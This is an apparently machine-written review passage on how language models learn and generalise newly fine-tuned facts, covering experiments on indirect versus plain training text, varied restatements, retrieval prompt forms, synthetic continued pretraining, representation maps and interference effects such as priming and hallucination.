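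The plain text stated each fact in ten wordings, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The indirect text only implied each fact, using two kinds of passage. In the first kind, four cities each have a colour, Copperton's is green, and the last line says that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The colours and the other three cities are random, so there is no point in remembering them. The second kind is a multiple-choice question that lists Copperton among four cities and gives only the letter of the right answer.

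A model can learn to predict "Copperton" in the plain text by making that word likely whenever "Andoria" and "capital" have just appeared. This doesn't help it predict "green" in the indirect text, where it has to work out that the capital is Copperton and then find Copperton's colour earlier in the passage.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with two ratios:

comparison ratio = p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Brightwater" after the same words),

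negation ratio = p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not").

Brightwater stands for any other invented city. A model that only links words that occur together should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, because the names are the same with or without "not". Llama 3 8B behaved this way after training on the plain text, when the logarithms of its comparison and negation ratios were 13.6 and 0.003. After training on the indirect text, the logarithms were 2.1 and 3.4. If these are natural logarithms, Copperton was then about eight times as likely as another city, and about thirty times as likely without "not" as with it.

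The two models also scored very differently on questions. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B.

| Question | After plain text | After indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which runs faster, the famous animal of Copperton or that of Northbridge? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
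| Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The last row shows results for the two-hop question. A bigger model, Llama 3 70B, did no better on it after plain text, scoring 35.0 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent after indirect text.

Some of the other rows are less informative. Zhang and colleagues note that a high multiple-choice score is uninformative for a model trained on multiple-choice questions. The third row isn't a test of the reversal curse, because the plain text gave the facts in both orders. Even the 38.8 per cent is far above the chance-level scores that Balesni's models got with two new facts, perhaps because there were only 20 animals to choose from and the prompt contained worked examples.

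The advantage was smaller for real facts. On questions needing more than one fact, about recent changes to Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4 per cent before either kind of training, 61.3 per cent after training on ordinary statements, and 74.6 per cent after training on indirect text.

### Is "true factual association" the right name?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain text mostly teaches a model which words occur together, while indirect text teaches it "true factual associations". They support this with a layer ablation, in which they reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values one layer at a time, starting from either the first layer or the last, and watched when the scores fell. In the models trained on plain text, answers to the simple question depended on changes in the middle layers, and multiple-choice answers on changes in the lowest third. In the models trained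 on indirect text, both depended on changes in the lowest third.

Facts in low layers are easier to use, presumably because the layers above can then work with the result. But not everything learnt in the low layers is usable. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the plain text, it answered every simple question correctly, but its two-hop score rose only from 38.8 to 40.5 per cent. They suggest that the model had learnt the word habit in the lower layers instead.

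A method called active forgetting worked better. The researchers trained the model on the plain text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. The two-hop score rose to 51.2 per cent, still far below 92.5. So plain sentences can teach a model something it can use, but the easy habit it learns seems to hinder this, because once the model predicts every word well, training has little left to correct.

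The word "co-occurrence" also fits the experiment less well than it seems to, because the indirect text weakens co-occurrence without removing it. Under the paper's definition, a fact has statistical co-occurrence if the right city appears with the country and the relation more often than any other city does. All four cities appear equally often within a single indirect passage. But Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each of the other 19 cities would appear in only about one in six if they were drawn at random.

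The indirect text clearly gives the model practice in using the fact. A model that predicts "green" correctly has gone from a description to an unnamed city and then to something else about that city. This is a two-hop question in which the second fact is in the prompt. The experiments on combining facts suggest that such practice matters a great deal, so it could explain much of the improvement even if the association is no "truer" in one model than in the other. It is safer to say that the model trained on indirect text learnt to use the fact, while the other model learnt to recite it.

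### Repeating a fact or varying it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested variety with invented facts instead of colour puzzles. They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters facts that mostly contradict common knowledge. One is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw the statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. Others saw 24 different examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, gave a consequence in some situation, or contrasted it with the usual rule.

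The researchers graded each answer both strictly and leniently. Suppose the question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only says Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state the fact but not use it. This difference was 26 to 28 percentage points after repetition and 3 to 4 points after varied examples.

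The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model may have seen something close to the test answers. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained models on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or a restatement of it. The gap between stating the fact and using it still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training on the same statement for eight times as many steps didn't consistently improve the models' use of it. The 24-prompt result is good evidence that a model doesn't need to see worked conclusions, though the gap can also shrink because a model states the fact less often.

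Variety made an even bigger difference when the researchers taught one model twenty facts in a row. They then asked it about the first nineteen and graded the answers strictly. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when every fact had come as a repeated statement, and 46 per cent when every fact had come with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

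A further experiment suggests that models do not necessarily retain a fact better when they learn it from varied text. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and changed the text style separately for the first fact and the later ten. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact.

| How the model learnt the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
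|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied wording in the later training helped the model retain what it had already learnt, but did not protect the fact it described. Smaller changes to the weights, rather than the wording itself, could explain some or all of the better retention. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changes the weights more than training for 24 steps on different examples, and the researchers did not control for this.

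A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain some trace of it. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition gave no correct answer about an earlier fact after all twenty rounds of training. But the original statement typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learnt it. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has lost access to the fact rather than the fact itself. They admit that the probability of one sentence is indirect evidence, and that their training also did more general harm. Even with varied examples, the average score on a set of unrelated tasks fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent.

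### Learning how to answer before learning the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on access in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. In most of their tests they used Pythia-410M, a small open model. They trained one copy on 1,000 invented capitals in plain statements, and a second copy on the same capitals in five forms, including "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, and an instruction to name the capital. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, using the same plain statements for both.

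Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99 per cent of the new countries tested. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy never gave the capital, and the second gave it 97.7 per cent of the time. Neither copy had been trained on this prompt form, and both had learnt the new facts from identical text, so the difference must come from what they had learnt before training on those facts.

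The earlier training didn't even have to be accurate. One version paired every country with another country's capital, and another was about currencies.

| Earlier training | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals in plain statements | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Capitals in five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals, as "Capital of A: B" | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 90.0% | 98.7% |

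The new form, "- Capital of X:", differed from the trained form "Capital of X:" only by the dash. On "X's capital is", which shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with the earlier training, the second copy scored only 16.5 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the first, so the five forms hadn't taught it to answer regardless of wording. The last few words before the answer mattered most. When the list prompt ended in "is" instead of a colon, the first copy's score rose from 0 to 94.8 per cent.

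To find out why, Jang and colleagues examined the hidden state at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. Using activation patching on the first copy, they saved this state at an early layer while the model processed "The capital of X is", then wrote it over the state at the colon in "- Capital of X:". Accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0 to 96.3 per cent. Putting the list prompt's state into the plain statement lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

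A state saved from a prompt about a different country brought accuracy to 95.1 per cent, and one from a prompt about a currency brought it to 94.6 per cent, so the saved state did not work by carrying the answer. Most of the effect came from a single direction, which the researchers obtained by comparing "The value of X is" with "The value of X:". Adding only that direction at the colon brought accuracy to 92.1 per cent. The model already had the capital in its weights, but the colon did not put the model into the state needed to produce it.

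The researchers then intervened during training instead. While the first copy learnt the new capitals from the usual plain statements, they moved its context state towards the states that other request forms produce. When they later tested it without any intervention, it completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training and 10.0 per cent when they had moved the state in random directions. The training text was the same in all three cases, so better examples can't explain the result.

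A model that fails a paraphrase test, completing one sentence but not a reworded one, may still have learnt the fact and not just a string of words. The first copy would have failed such a test even though it had learnt the facts, because it could not retrieve them from a prompt ending in a colon. A researcher can check for this by testing the same request form on facts the model learnt long ago, or by training the model on that form with unrelated facts. If the missing answers appear after that training, the model had already learnt the facts.

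Jang and colleagues say that the context state doesn't explain all failures of recall. They got similar results with currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, but they only varied how they asked for the trained fact, always starting from the country, organisation or person it was about. The size of the effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had already learned more about such prompts, scored 60.3 per cent on the list form without the extra training. A large chat model has been trained on so many questions and lists that a gap as wide as 0 to 97.7 per cent is unlikely for common forms.

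### The same lesson in 2023

Allen-Zhu and Li had already tested whether a model needs to see a fact in several forms, in a 2023 companion to their work on reversal. They again trained small models on invented biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. This time the questions gave the name and asked for a fact. The table shows how the scores depended on the original biographies.

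| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

When the training data had only one biography per person, the models memorised the texts almost perfectly but still couldn't answer questions about the people. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the data didn't help.

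To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to everything that came earlier, such as the date of birth and the university, and a question that gave only the name didn't supply those cues. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right nearly every time, even before the text had mentioned any of the six facts, because the model now linked the employer directly to the person. The date of birth was the one exception among the unvaried facts, and it supports this explanation. It always came straight after the name, and the models could answer 33 per cent of questions about it.

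Allen-Zhu and Li also reported two earlier results similar to Jang's. When the original training included questions and answers about half the people, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, even when each person had only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for the test, because the models first learnt from the questions and only later connected the answers with the biographies. They also found that including varied biographies of some people improved the models' answers about people who had only one. The extra biographies contained no information about the second group, so they must have taught the models a better way to store or retrieve facts in general.

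### Letting the model draw the inferences first

Writing varied text by hand is slow, but a language model can generate it. Lampinen and Chaudhry started from the observation that models reason better about facts in the prompt than about facts in the weights. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, reversed Berglund's celebrity facts almost perfectly when its prompt contained the whole training set. After fine-tuning on the same set, it scored close to zero because it chose names it had learnt to produce, whatever the question.

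So they had a model read the training text in its prompt and write down what followed from it, then added these inferences to the text for fine-tuning. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for rewordings and logically equivalent statements. In another, they gave it the entire training set and asked for every consequence of one document in it. Fine-tuning on the expanded text brought the celebrity score close to that of the model with the whole training set in its prompt.

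The method also helped with nonsense comparisons, syllogisms and a large invented system of categories, where the fine-tuned model sometimes did better than the one with the facts in its prompt. The method even improved answers to simple rewordings. Questions about categories that the training text mentioned only once stayed hard in every condition.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied rewriting on a much larger scale. They started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each text, GPT-4 Turbo listed the important people, places and ideas, then described how pairs and triples of them were related in the text. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. They trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the sources.

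Having the books available when answering would have improved the model's accuracy by a certain amount, and training on the synthetic text gave it 80 per cent of that improvement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this figure. The gains were roughly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same amount. Simple rephrasing did much worse, and additional paraphrases soon stopped being worth much. Yang and colleagues put this down to a lack of diversity, since a paraphrase of a textbook still isn't a lecture or a discussion of it. (Synthetic document finetuning uses generated text in a similar way to get a model to treat a chosen claim as true.)

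### Better learning or answers in the text?

Some of these successes may arise because the added training text already contains the tested answers. Lampinen and Chaudhry's prompt for single sentences includes the example that if trillips are taller than zax, then zax are shorter than trillips. They test a model trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" on whether glon are less dangerous than femp. A model that follows the example when generating training text will write exactly that sentence, so the fine-tuned model may only have to recall it. Training on reversed text works for the same reason. The descriptions of pairs and triples in Yang's synthetic text could likewise state connections that a reader of the original would have had to infer.

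Lampinen and Chaudhry say that the reversals and syllogisms were implicit in the data all along, and that writing them out makes them easier to use at test time. The model works out these consequences itself, without new information from outside, much as a person does when she thinks through what she has just read. But on this view the thinking happens before the training, and the training stores its results. This doesn't show that a model will infer anything from a fact after learning it.

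In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that language models mostly lack the capacity for latent learning. The term comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but later, when they needed them, they ran straight to the right places. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" from this sentence, even if it knows how to answer questions of that form.

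If that is right, adding inferences to the training text has a weakness, because someone has to guess in advance which questions will matter. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to keep the original text and put the relevant part back into the prompt when a question comes up. This helped with many of the failures in their experiments, but they used an "oracle" that always found the right text. A real search system would have to find the Andoria sentence even when the question mentions only Copperton or a foreign minister.

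Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because variety has also helped in experiments where the added text could not have contained the answers. Sentences about currencies can't reveal a country's capital, and varied biographies of one person can't reveal facts about another. In O'Neill's control, restatements of the Zorvathine fact reduced the gap without mentioning vessels or liquid nitrogen. Jang's intervention during training added no text.

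However, in the tests that showed these gains, the question named the thing the model had learnt about, and any further fact it needed was one the model already knew well, such as how cold liquid nitrogen is. Restatements have helped much less when a question requires a link that wasn't practised in training. Berglund's models were trained on thirty paraphrases of each celebrity fact in each order it appeared in, but they still couldn't reverse the facts. Balesni's models were trained on thirty wordings of every fact in a chain, but they couldn't combine the facts without writing out the steps. Varied restatements seem to make a fact available from more prompts that start from its subject, but they don't make it available from prompts that start from the other end.

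The indirect text about Andoria is the most interesting exception. No passage mentioned Andoria and lions together, so the training text didn't contain the answers, but the model still answered 92.5 per cent of the two-hop questions. The text made the model use each fact as a step towards something else, rather than only restating it. However, the result comes from only 20 pairs of facts, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to rewrite ordinary text in this way.

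A fairer comparison would leave one kind of consequence out of the training text. A researcher could train one model on hundreds of generated documents about Andoria, covering its parliament, airports and newspapers, after removing every sentence that says or implies where the embassies are. She would train a second model on the same amount of text that only restates which city is the capital, then ask both models about the embassies. If the first model did better, the richer text would have improved what it could infer from the fact. If they did equally well, much of the advantage of richer text in other tests would probably come from the text having already supplied the answers.

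## Does a new fact join the structure that the model already has?

A model may answer several questions about Copperton correctly and still represent the city differently from cities it had already learned about, so researchers have to look at hidden states as well as answers. In the work on two-hop questions, fine-tuning taught a model to answer "Japan" without bringing its hidden state any closer to the one for Japan, which is one discouraging sign. Two experiments from 2026 more directly tested when new information joins a structure the model already has.

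### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built a small world in which a formula gives the right answer to every question. It contains 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map that the model never sees. Each city has a random number for a name, such as c_1234, and the training text consists of questions and answers that use these names. For example, the distance between c_0865 and c_4879 is 769.

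The other six tasks are to find the compass direction from one city to another, the angle that three cities form, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines between cities cross. Park trained six-layer transformers from scratch on one or more of these tasks, with a million examples of each.

Park also gives a formal definition of what such a model might learn. Each thing eᵢ in the world has properties zᵢ, which here are a city's two coordinates. A task Tₖ computes an answer from the properties of a few things, and the model M receives only the names and the answers. It has learnt a world representation if there is a probe P for which

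P(M(eᵢ)) ≈ zᵢ for every thing eᵢ,

where M(eᵢ) is the hidden state that the model produces for the name.

Unlike Li and colleagues, Park doesn't require the probe to be simple or the map to affect the model's output, but Park's probes were linear and were tested on cities left out of the fitting. Under Park's definition, adding a city should add one pair of coordinates. The seven formulas then give the right answer to every question about that city without changing any old answer.

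The model that learnt all seven tasks formed a map of the world that Park could see just by plotting its hidden states along the directions in which they varied most. Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one of the new cities. Park also mixed in some of the original training data to prevent forgetting. Park wanted to know whether the model could then use the new cities in the other six tasks.

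For tasks with a numerical answer, Park scored the improvement as

log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities).

If the average error on Atlantis was 1,000 before fine-tuning and 100 afterwards, and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the error on Atlantis is as low as the error on ordinary cities.

After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the Atlantis cities only in questions about distance. After fine-tuning on angles, it improved considerably on all the tasks. A lack of information can't explain the difference, because each new city appeared in about a thousand distances or more, far more than are needed to locate a point on a map. Treutlein and colleagues' models identified a hidden city from distances, but they had already learned about that city, whereas nothing in Park's model corresponded to Atlantis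 before fine-tuning.

### Why distances kept the new cities apart

Park looked for an explanation in models trained on one task each. The hidden states for cities formed a two-dimensional sheet in the angle model and long threads in the distance model. Linear probes could recover coordinates from most of these models, so the differences lay largely in parts of the hidden states that the probes did not use.

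To compare two models, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one makes a table showing how similar its hidden states are for every pair of cities. With the tables K and L centred so that their rows and columns average zero,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the cities in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. Among single-task models, it fell as low as 0.48, and the distance model was the least like the others. Models trained on two tasks were much more alike, with every comparison above 0.84, and on average this held even for models that had no task in common.

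Park calls a task "divergent" if a model trained on it alone has low CKA with models trained on each of the other tasks. Surprisingly, if two tasks had produced similar single-task models, fine-tuning the seven-task model on one was more likely to make the Atlantis cities usable in the other. Park hypothesizes that training on a divergent task changes parts of the hidden state that the shared map does not use, so the model can solve the new distance questions without placing the cities on the map.

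The next experiment used two tasks at once. If the tasks simply add what each can teach, the improvement on task i after training on tasks j and k should equal the better of the two separate results:

Impᵢ(Dⱼ ∪ Dₖ) = max(Impᵢ(Dⱼ), Impᵢ(Dₖ)).

Suppose training on angles alone brings the score on compass questions to 0.7, and training on distances alone brings it to 0.1. Training on both should then give 0.7. Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks, with four runs each. Every pair that scored clearly below this expectation included distance. The added distances were correct and did not replace any examples of the other task, yet the model scored lower than it would have with the other task alone.

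The hidden states showed the same split. Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances than when it had not. When Park trained another model with Atlantis in the data from the start, the probe located the new cities as well as any others, so their position in the middle of the ocean did not cause the errors. Including distances in the fine-tuning also harmed a wider model with about four times as many parameters.

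This is good evidence that a model can have room on its map for a new thing and still represent what it learns about that thing outside the map. The explanation is less certain. Distance is the only clearly divergent task, so the general claim about divergent tasks rests on one example. Park describes the findings as correlational and does not know what makes distance different. No experiment moved an Atlantis city by editing its hidden state, which would have tested whether the model uses the new positions as it uses the old ones.

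### What a world of coordinates can show about sentences

With ordinary text, it is hard to say exactly which answers a new fact should change. In Park's world the formulas determine this, so a failure can't be blamed on a badly chosen question. One clear failure is enough to refute the idea that new facts automatically join a well-organised internal picture. As Park puts it, modularity in the forward pass does not imply modularity in the backward pass. This means that a model may use one shared map to answer questions, but training may not follow that map when it changes the weights.

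The experiment can't show how often this happens with sentences. The training data for each Atlantis city contained enough measurements to determine everything the model needed to represent about it, whereas "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" leaves nearly everything about Copperton unspecified. However, the word "capital" appears in many other texts in a language model's training data, while Park's city numbers had no such associations. A language model might therefore place Copperton among capitals more easily than Park's model placed Atlantis on a map.

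Two equally informative descriptions of a city may also have different effects on a language model. One could teach a model about some invented cities by their distances from real ones and about others by their neighbours and regions, then check whether a probe fitted to real cities locates both groups. Until someone does this, the result about distances is more a reason for caution than a prediction about Copperton.

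### From Paris to Munich by way of a crab

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze studied which existing knowledge helps a language model learn something new. They took a real relation that the models already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned each model on the animals for some of the places, without mentioning the continents. The question was whether a model that learned "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

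The training sentences presented the pairs as details from a novel, as in "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", so learning them did not mean learning anything false about the world. Each pair appeared 80 times across four wordings, and the test used a fifth. Every model learnt its training pairs perfectly, so a low score on new places could not be due to a failure to learn those pairs.

The hypothesis was that the model would generalise well if a linear probe could already read the old relation from its hidden states. To see why, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model learns a score for "crab" by adding the state for Paris and subtracting the state for Tokyo. A positive score means "crab" and a negative one means "zebra".

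| | Continent linearly readable | Continent not linearly readable |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, trained as "crab" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tokyo, trained as "zebra" | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Paris minus Tokyo | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Munich, not in the training data | (1, −1), score 2, "crab" | (−1, −1), score −2, "zebra" |
| Osaka, not in the training data | (−1, −1), score −2, "zebra" | (−1, 1), score 2, "crab" |

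In the first case, the first number shows the continent, so the simple rule that the model learns from Paris and Tokyo also works for Munich and Osaka. In the second case, the continent depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. Later layers could work this out by multiplying the two numbers, so the model might name every city's continent correctly. But the simple rule that it learns from Paris and Tokyo gives the wrong animal for both Munich and Osaka.

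Mehri and Schütze tested eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, including the headquarters of companies and the region of a town. They measured three things for each relation:

- **Recall** is how often the original model chooses the right answer to the old question, such as the continent of Paris.
- **Pre-linearity** is how well a linear probe predicts that answer from the original model's hidden state at the name, for subjects it was not fitted on, minus the score from always guessing the commonest answer.
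- **Generalisation** is how often the fine-tuned model chooses the right animal for subjects it has not seen with an animal.

Within each model, pre-linearity and generalisation correlated across the relations at r = 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. Recall correlated less strongly with generalisation, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall two relations equally well and still generalise much better from new facts about one of them.

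### What the controls rule out

Other factors could explain a high correlation. Relations with fewer possible answers or more examples are easier for both the probe and the fine-tuned model, and common names may have better representations than rare ones. Mehri and Schütze therefore calculated partial correlations, which compare the parts of the two scores that the controls cannot predict. They controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. With all four controls, r was still 0.70 to 0.82.

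When they reversed the comparison and controlled for pre-linearity, recall still correlated with generalisation at 0.40 to 0.58, so recall has some predictive value of its own. Using animals as the labels made almost no difference. In the smallest model, labels from thirteen other categories, including artefacts and substances other than food, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Each mistake can be translated back into an ordinary answer, so a model that gives Munich the zebra has in effect answered "Asia". The probe's three highest-ranked answers included the model's wrong answer in 21.5 per cent of 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. For the original model's own three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5 per cent and 7.3 per cent after shuffling. The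 probe's ranking predicts the errors better, though neither ranking explains most of them.

These results don't prove that linear structure causes the generalisation, because nobody changed the structure and measured the effect. Texts that describe European cities in similar ways might make the continent easy for a probe to read and separately help fine-tuning generalise. A direct test would be to take a relation that a model recalls well but a probe reads badly, train the model until the probe reads it well, and check whether new labels then generalise to the right cases.

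The two scores are also rather similar by design, which makes their high correlation less surprising. The probe uses the model's hidden states to learn from some subjects and predict the answers for others. Fine-tuning on the animals does much the same, with new names for the answers. The correlation is still informative because fine-tuning changes all the weights of a large model, so it could have made use of everything the model can recall. Apparently it didn't, and it behaved much like fitting a simple probe instead.

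This experiment also differs from the Andoria case because Munich was already in the model, while Copperton is new to it. Training on a great deal of text had formed Munich's hidden state, and only its animal was new. Park's experiment involved placing a new thing in an existing structure, and a readable map was not enough for that. Together, the two results suggest that a new fact about a familiar thing can spread through structure the model already has, while a new thing must first be placed in that structure.

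### When a fact spreads too far

A new fact can also change answers that have nothing to do with it. Sun and colleagues, whose models learnt to associate joy with vermilion and then used the word for polluted water, measured this with a priming score:

priming score = average of p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt),

taken over test prompts that ask for the same kind of thing. If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, that prompt contributes a ratio of 200. A large ratio can come from a small change in probability, but in some cases the keyword replaced an answer that the model had been confident about.

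The texts used twelve keywords, three each of colours, places, jobs and foods, with 110 texts for each keyword. The texts ranged from plain true facts to stories with the words in random order. During ordinary training, the researchers replaced one text in each batch of eight with the chosen text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They also tried showing it only once every 20 batches, and three showings were enough to produce the pattern they had found, in which keywords that were more surprising beforehand spread more.

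A text about a colour affected prompts about countries or jobs much less than it affected other prompts about colours. How surprising a text was predicted priming much less well when the text was in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. This suggests that the problem comes more from how training stores a fact than from the fact itself.

### Unfamiliar facts and wrong answers

Learning many unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at answering questions it could already answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with real facts and Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the model each question 170 times, with ten different sets of worked examples. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and grouped the known facts by how often the model answered correctly when it always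 chose the most probable next word.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. Each row of the table shows a model fine-tuned on a single kind of fact. The earlier score was measured when the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and the later score after 50 passes.

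| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, early → late | Questions it had always answered correctly, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The last row shows that after learning unknown facts thoroughly, the model failed almost half the questions that it had previously answered correctly every time. The model learnt unknown facts more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, unknown facts did little harm, mainly because the model had not yet learnt most of them.

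Across the mixed training sets, a simple formula fitted the accuracy quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learnt) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learnt).

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half of it consists of unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with equal halves, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0 per cent at the early stopping point to 38.8 per cent at the end. The effect also reached types of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning, so learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation. For these types of question, the corresponding drop was 3.0 points instead of 8.3.

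Gekhman and colleagues think that training a model on answers it has no basis for teaches it a habit of producing such answers. They mention a related result by Kang and colleagues (2024), whose fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions as they had learnt to respond to unfamiliar training examples. But accuracy could also fall because storing the new facts damaged old ones, as happened when models learnt many facts in succession.

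In one experiment, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", and accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8 per cent throughout. This result fits both explanations, because the change removed both the practice in guessing and the need to store thousands of new facts. The model also answered only 59 per cent of the questions at the early point and 56 per cent at the end. It therefore gave right answers to about 36 and 34 per cent of all the questions, fewer than the model that always answered, and it had not learnt the new facts.

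The main experiment used one model from 2023, though Gekhman and colleagues cite a separate study that used multiple-choice questions and got results that agreed. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) objects that such work mostly mixed several types of knowledge in training and tested only question answering. Mixing the types makes it hard to tell which kind of new fact causes the harm. Gekhman's team also avoided invented facts because they feared these might behave differently, so the size of the harm may be different for Andoria.

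### Integration and interference

Learning a new fact can change a model's answers to questions that the training text did not cover. This is integration when the answer depends on the new fact. For example, a model that has learnt that Copperton is the capital of Andoria might also answer that foreign embassies in Andoria are in Copperton. It is interference when the answer does not depend on the fact, as when the same model becomes more likely to call Copperton the capital of Norway.

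Interference changes the language model without refining its world model. Learning that someone associates joy with vermilion is no reason to change an answer about the colour of sand. The new answers are usually less accurate than the old ones. The world model also becomes coarser, because the language model now gives the same colour for sand, skin and polluted water, which it previously distinguished.

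The two effects may still have a common cause. When training changes a model's response to one prompt, the change probably carries over to prompts with similar hidden states. This gives the right answer for Munich, because Munich resembles Paris in the property that determines the animal. But the question about sand resembles the text about joy mainly in that both call for a colour, so the model answers it wrongly. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Sun and colleagues could not find the mechanism, and their results differed between models. In PaLM 2, priming rose together with memorisation of the text during the first few steps of training, but in Llama and Gemma it did not.

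They did find two ways to reduce the spread. One was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word. For example, the new version called ripe bananas bright red-orange before calling them vermilion. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models. Simply rewording the text or adding consequences of the claim helped less.

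The other method was to cancel the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96 per cent, while the model still remembered the text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Keeping only the largest 15 per cent of the changes had preserved both the memory and the priming. A model can therefore memorise a text without most of the interference from priming.

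But Sun and colleagues measured whether the model could complete the original text, not whether it could still draw the right conclusions from it. Cancelling the largest changes may have removed useful consequences along with the harmful ones, and a priming score alone can't be used to distinguish the two. One could test this by applying the method to a model that has learnt about Andoria and asking it about both the embassies and Norway.

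## Does the model treat what it was taught as true?

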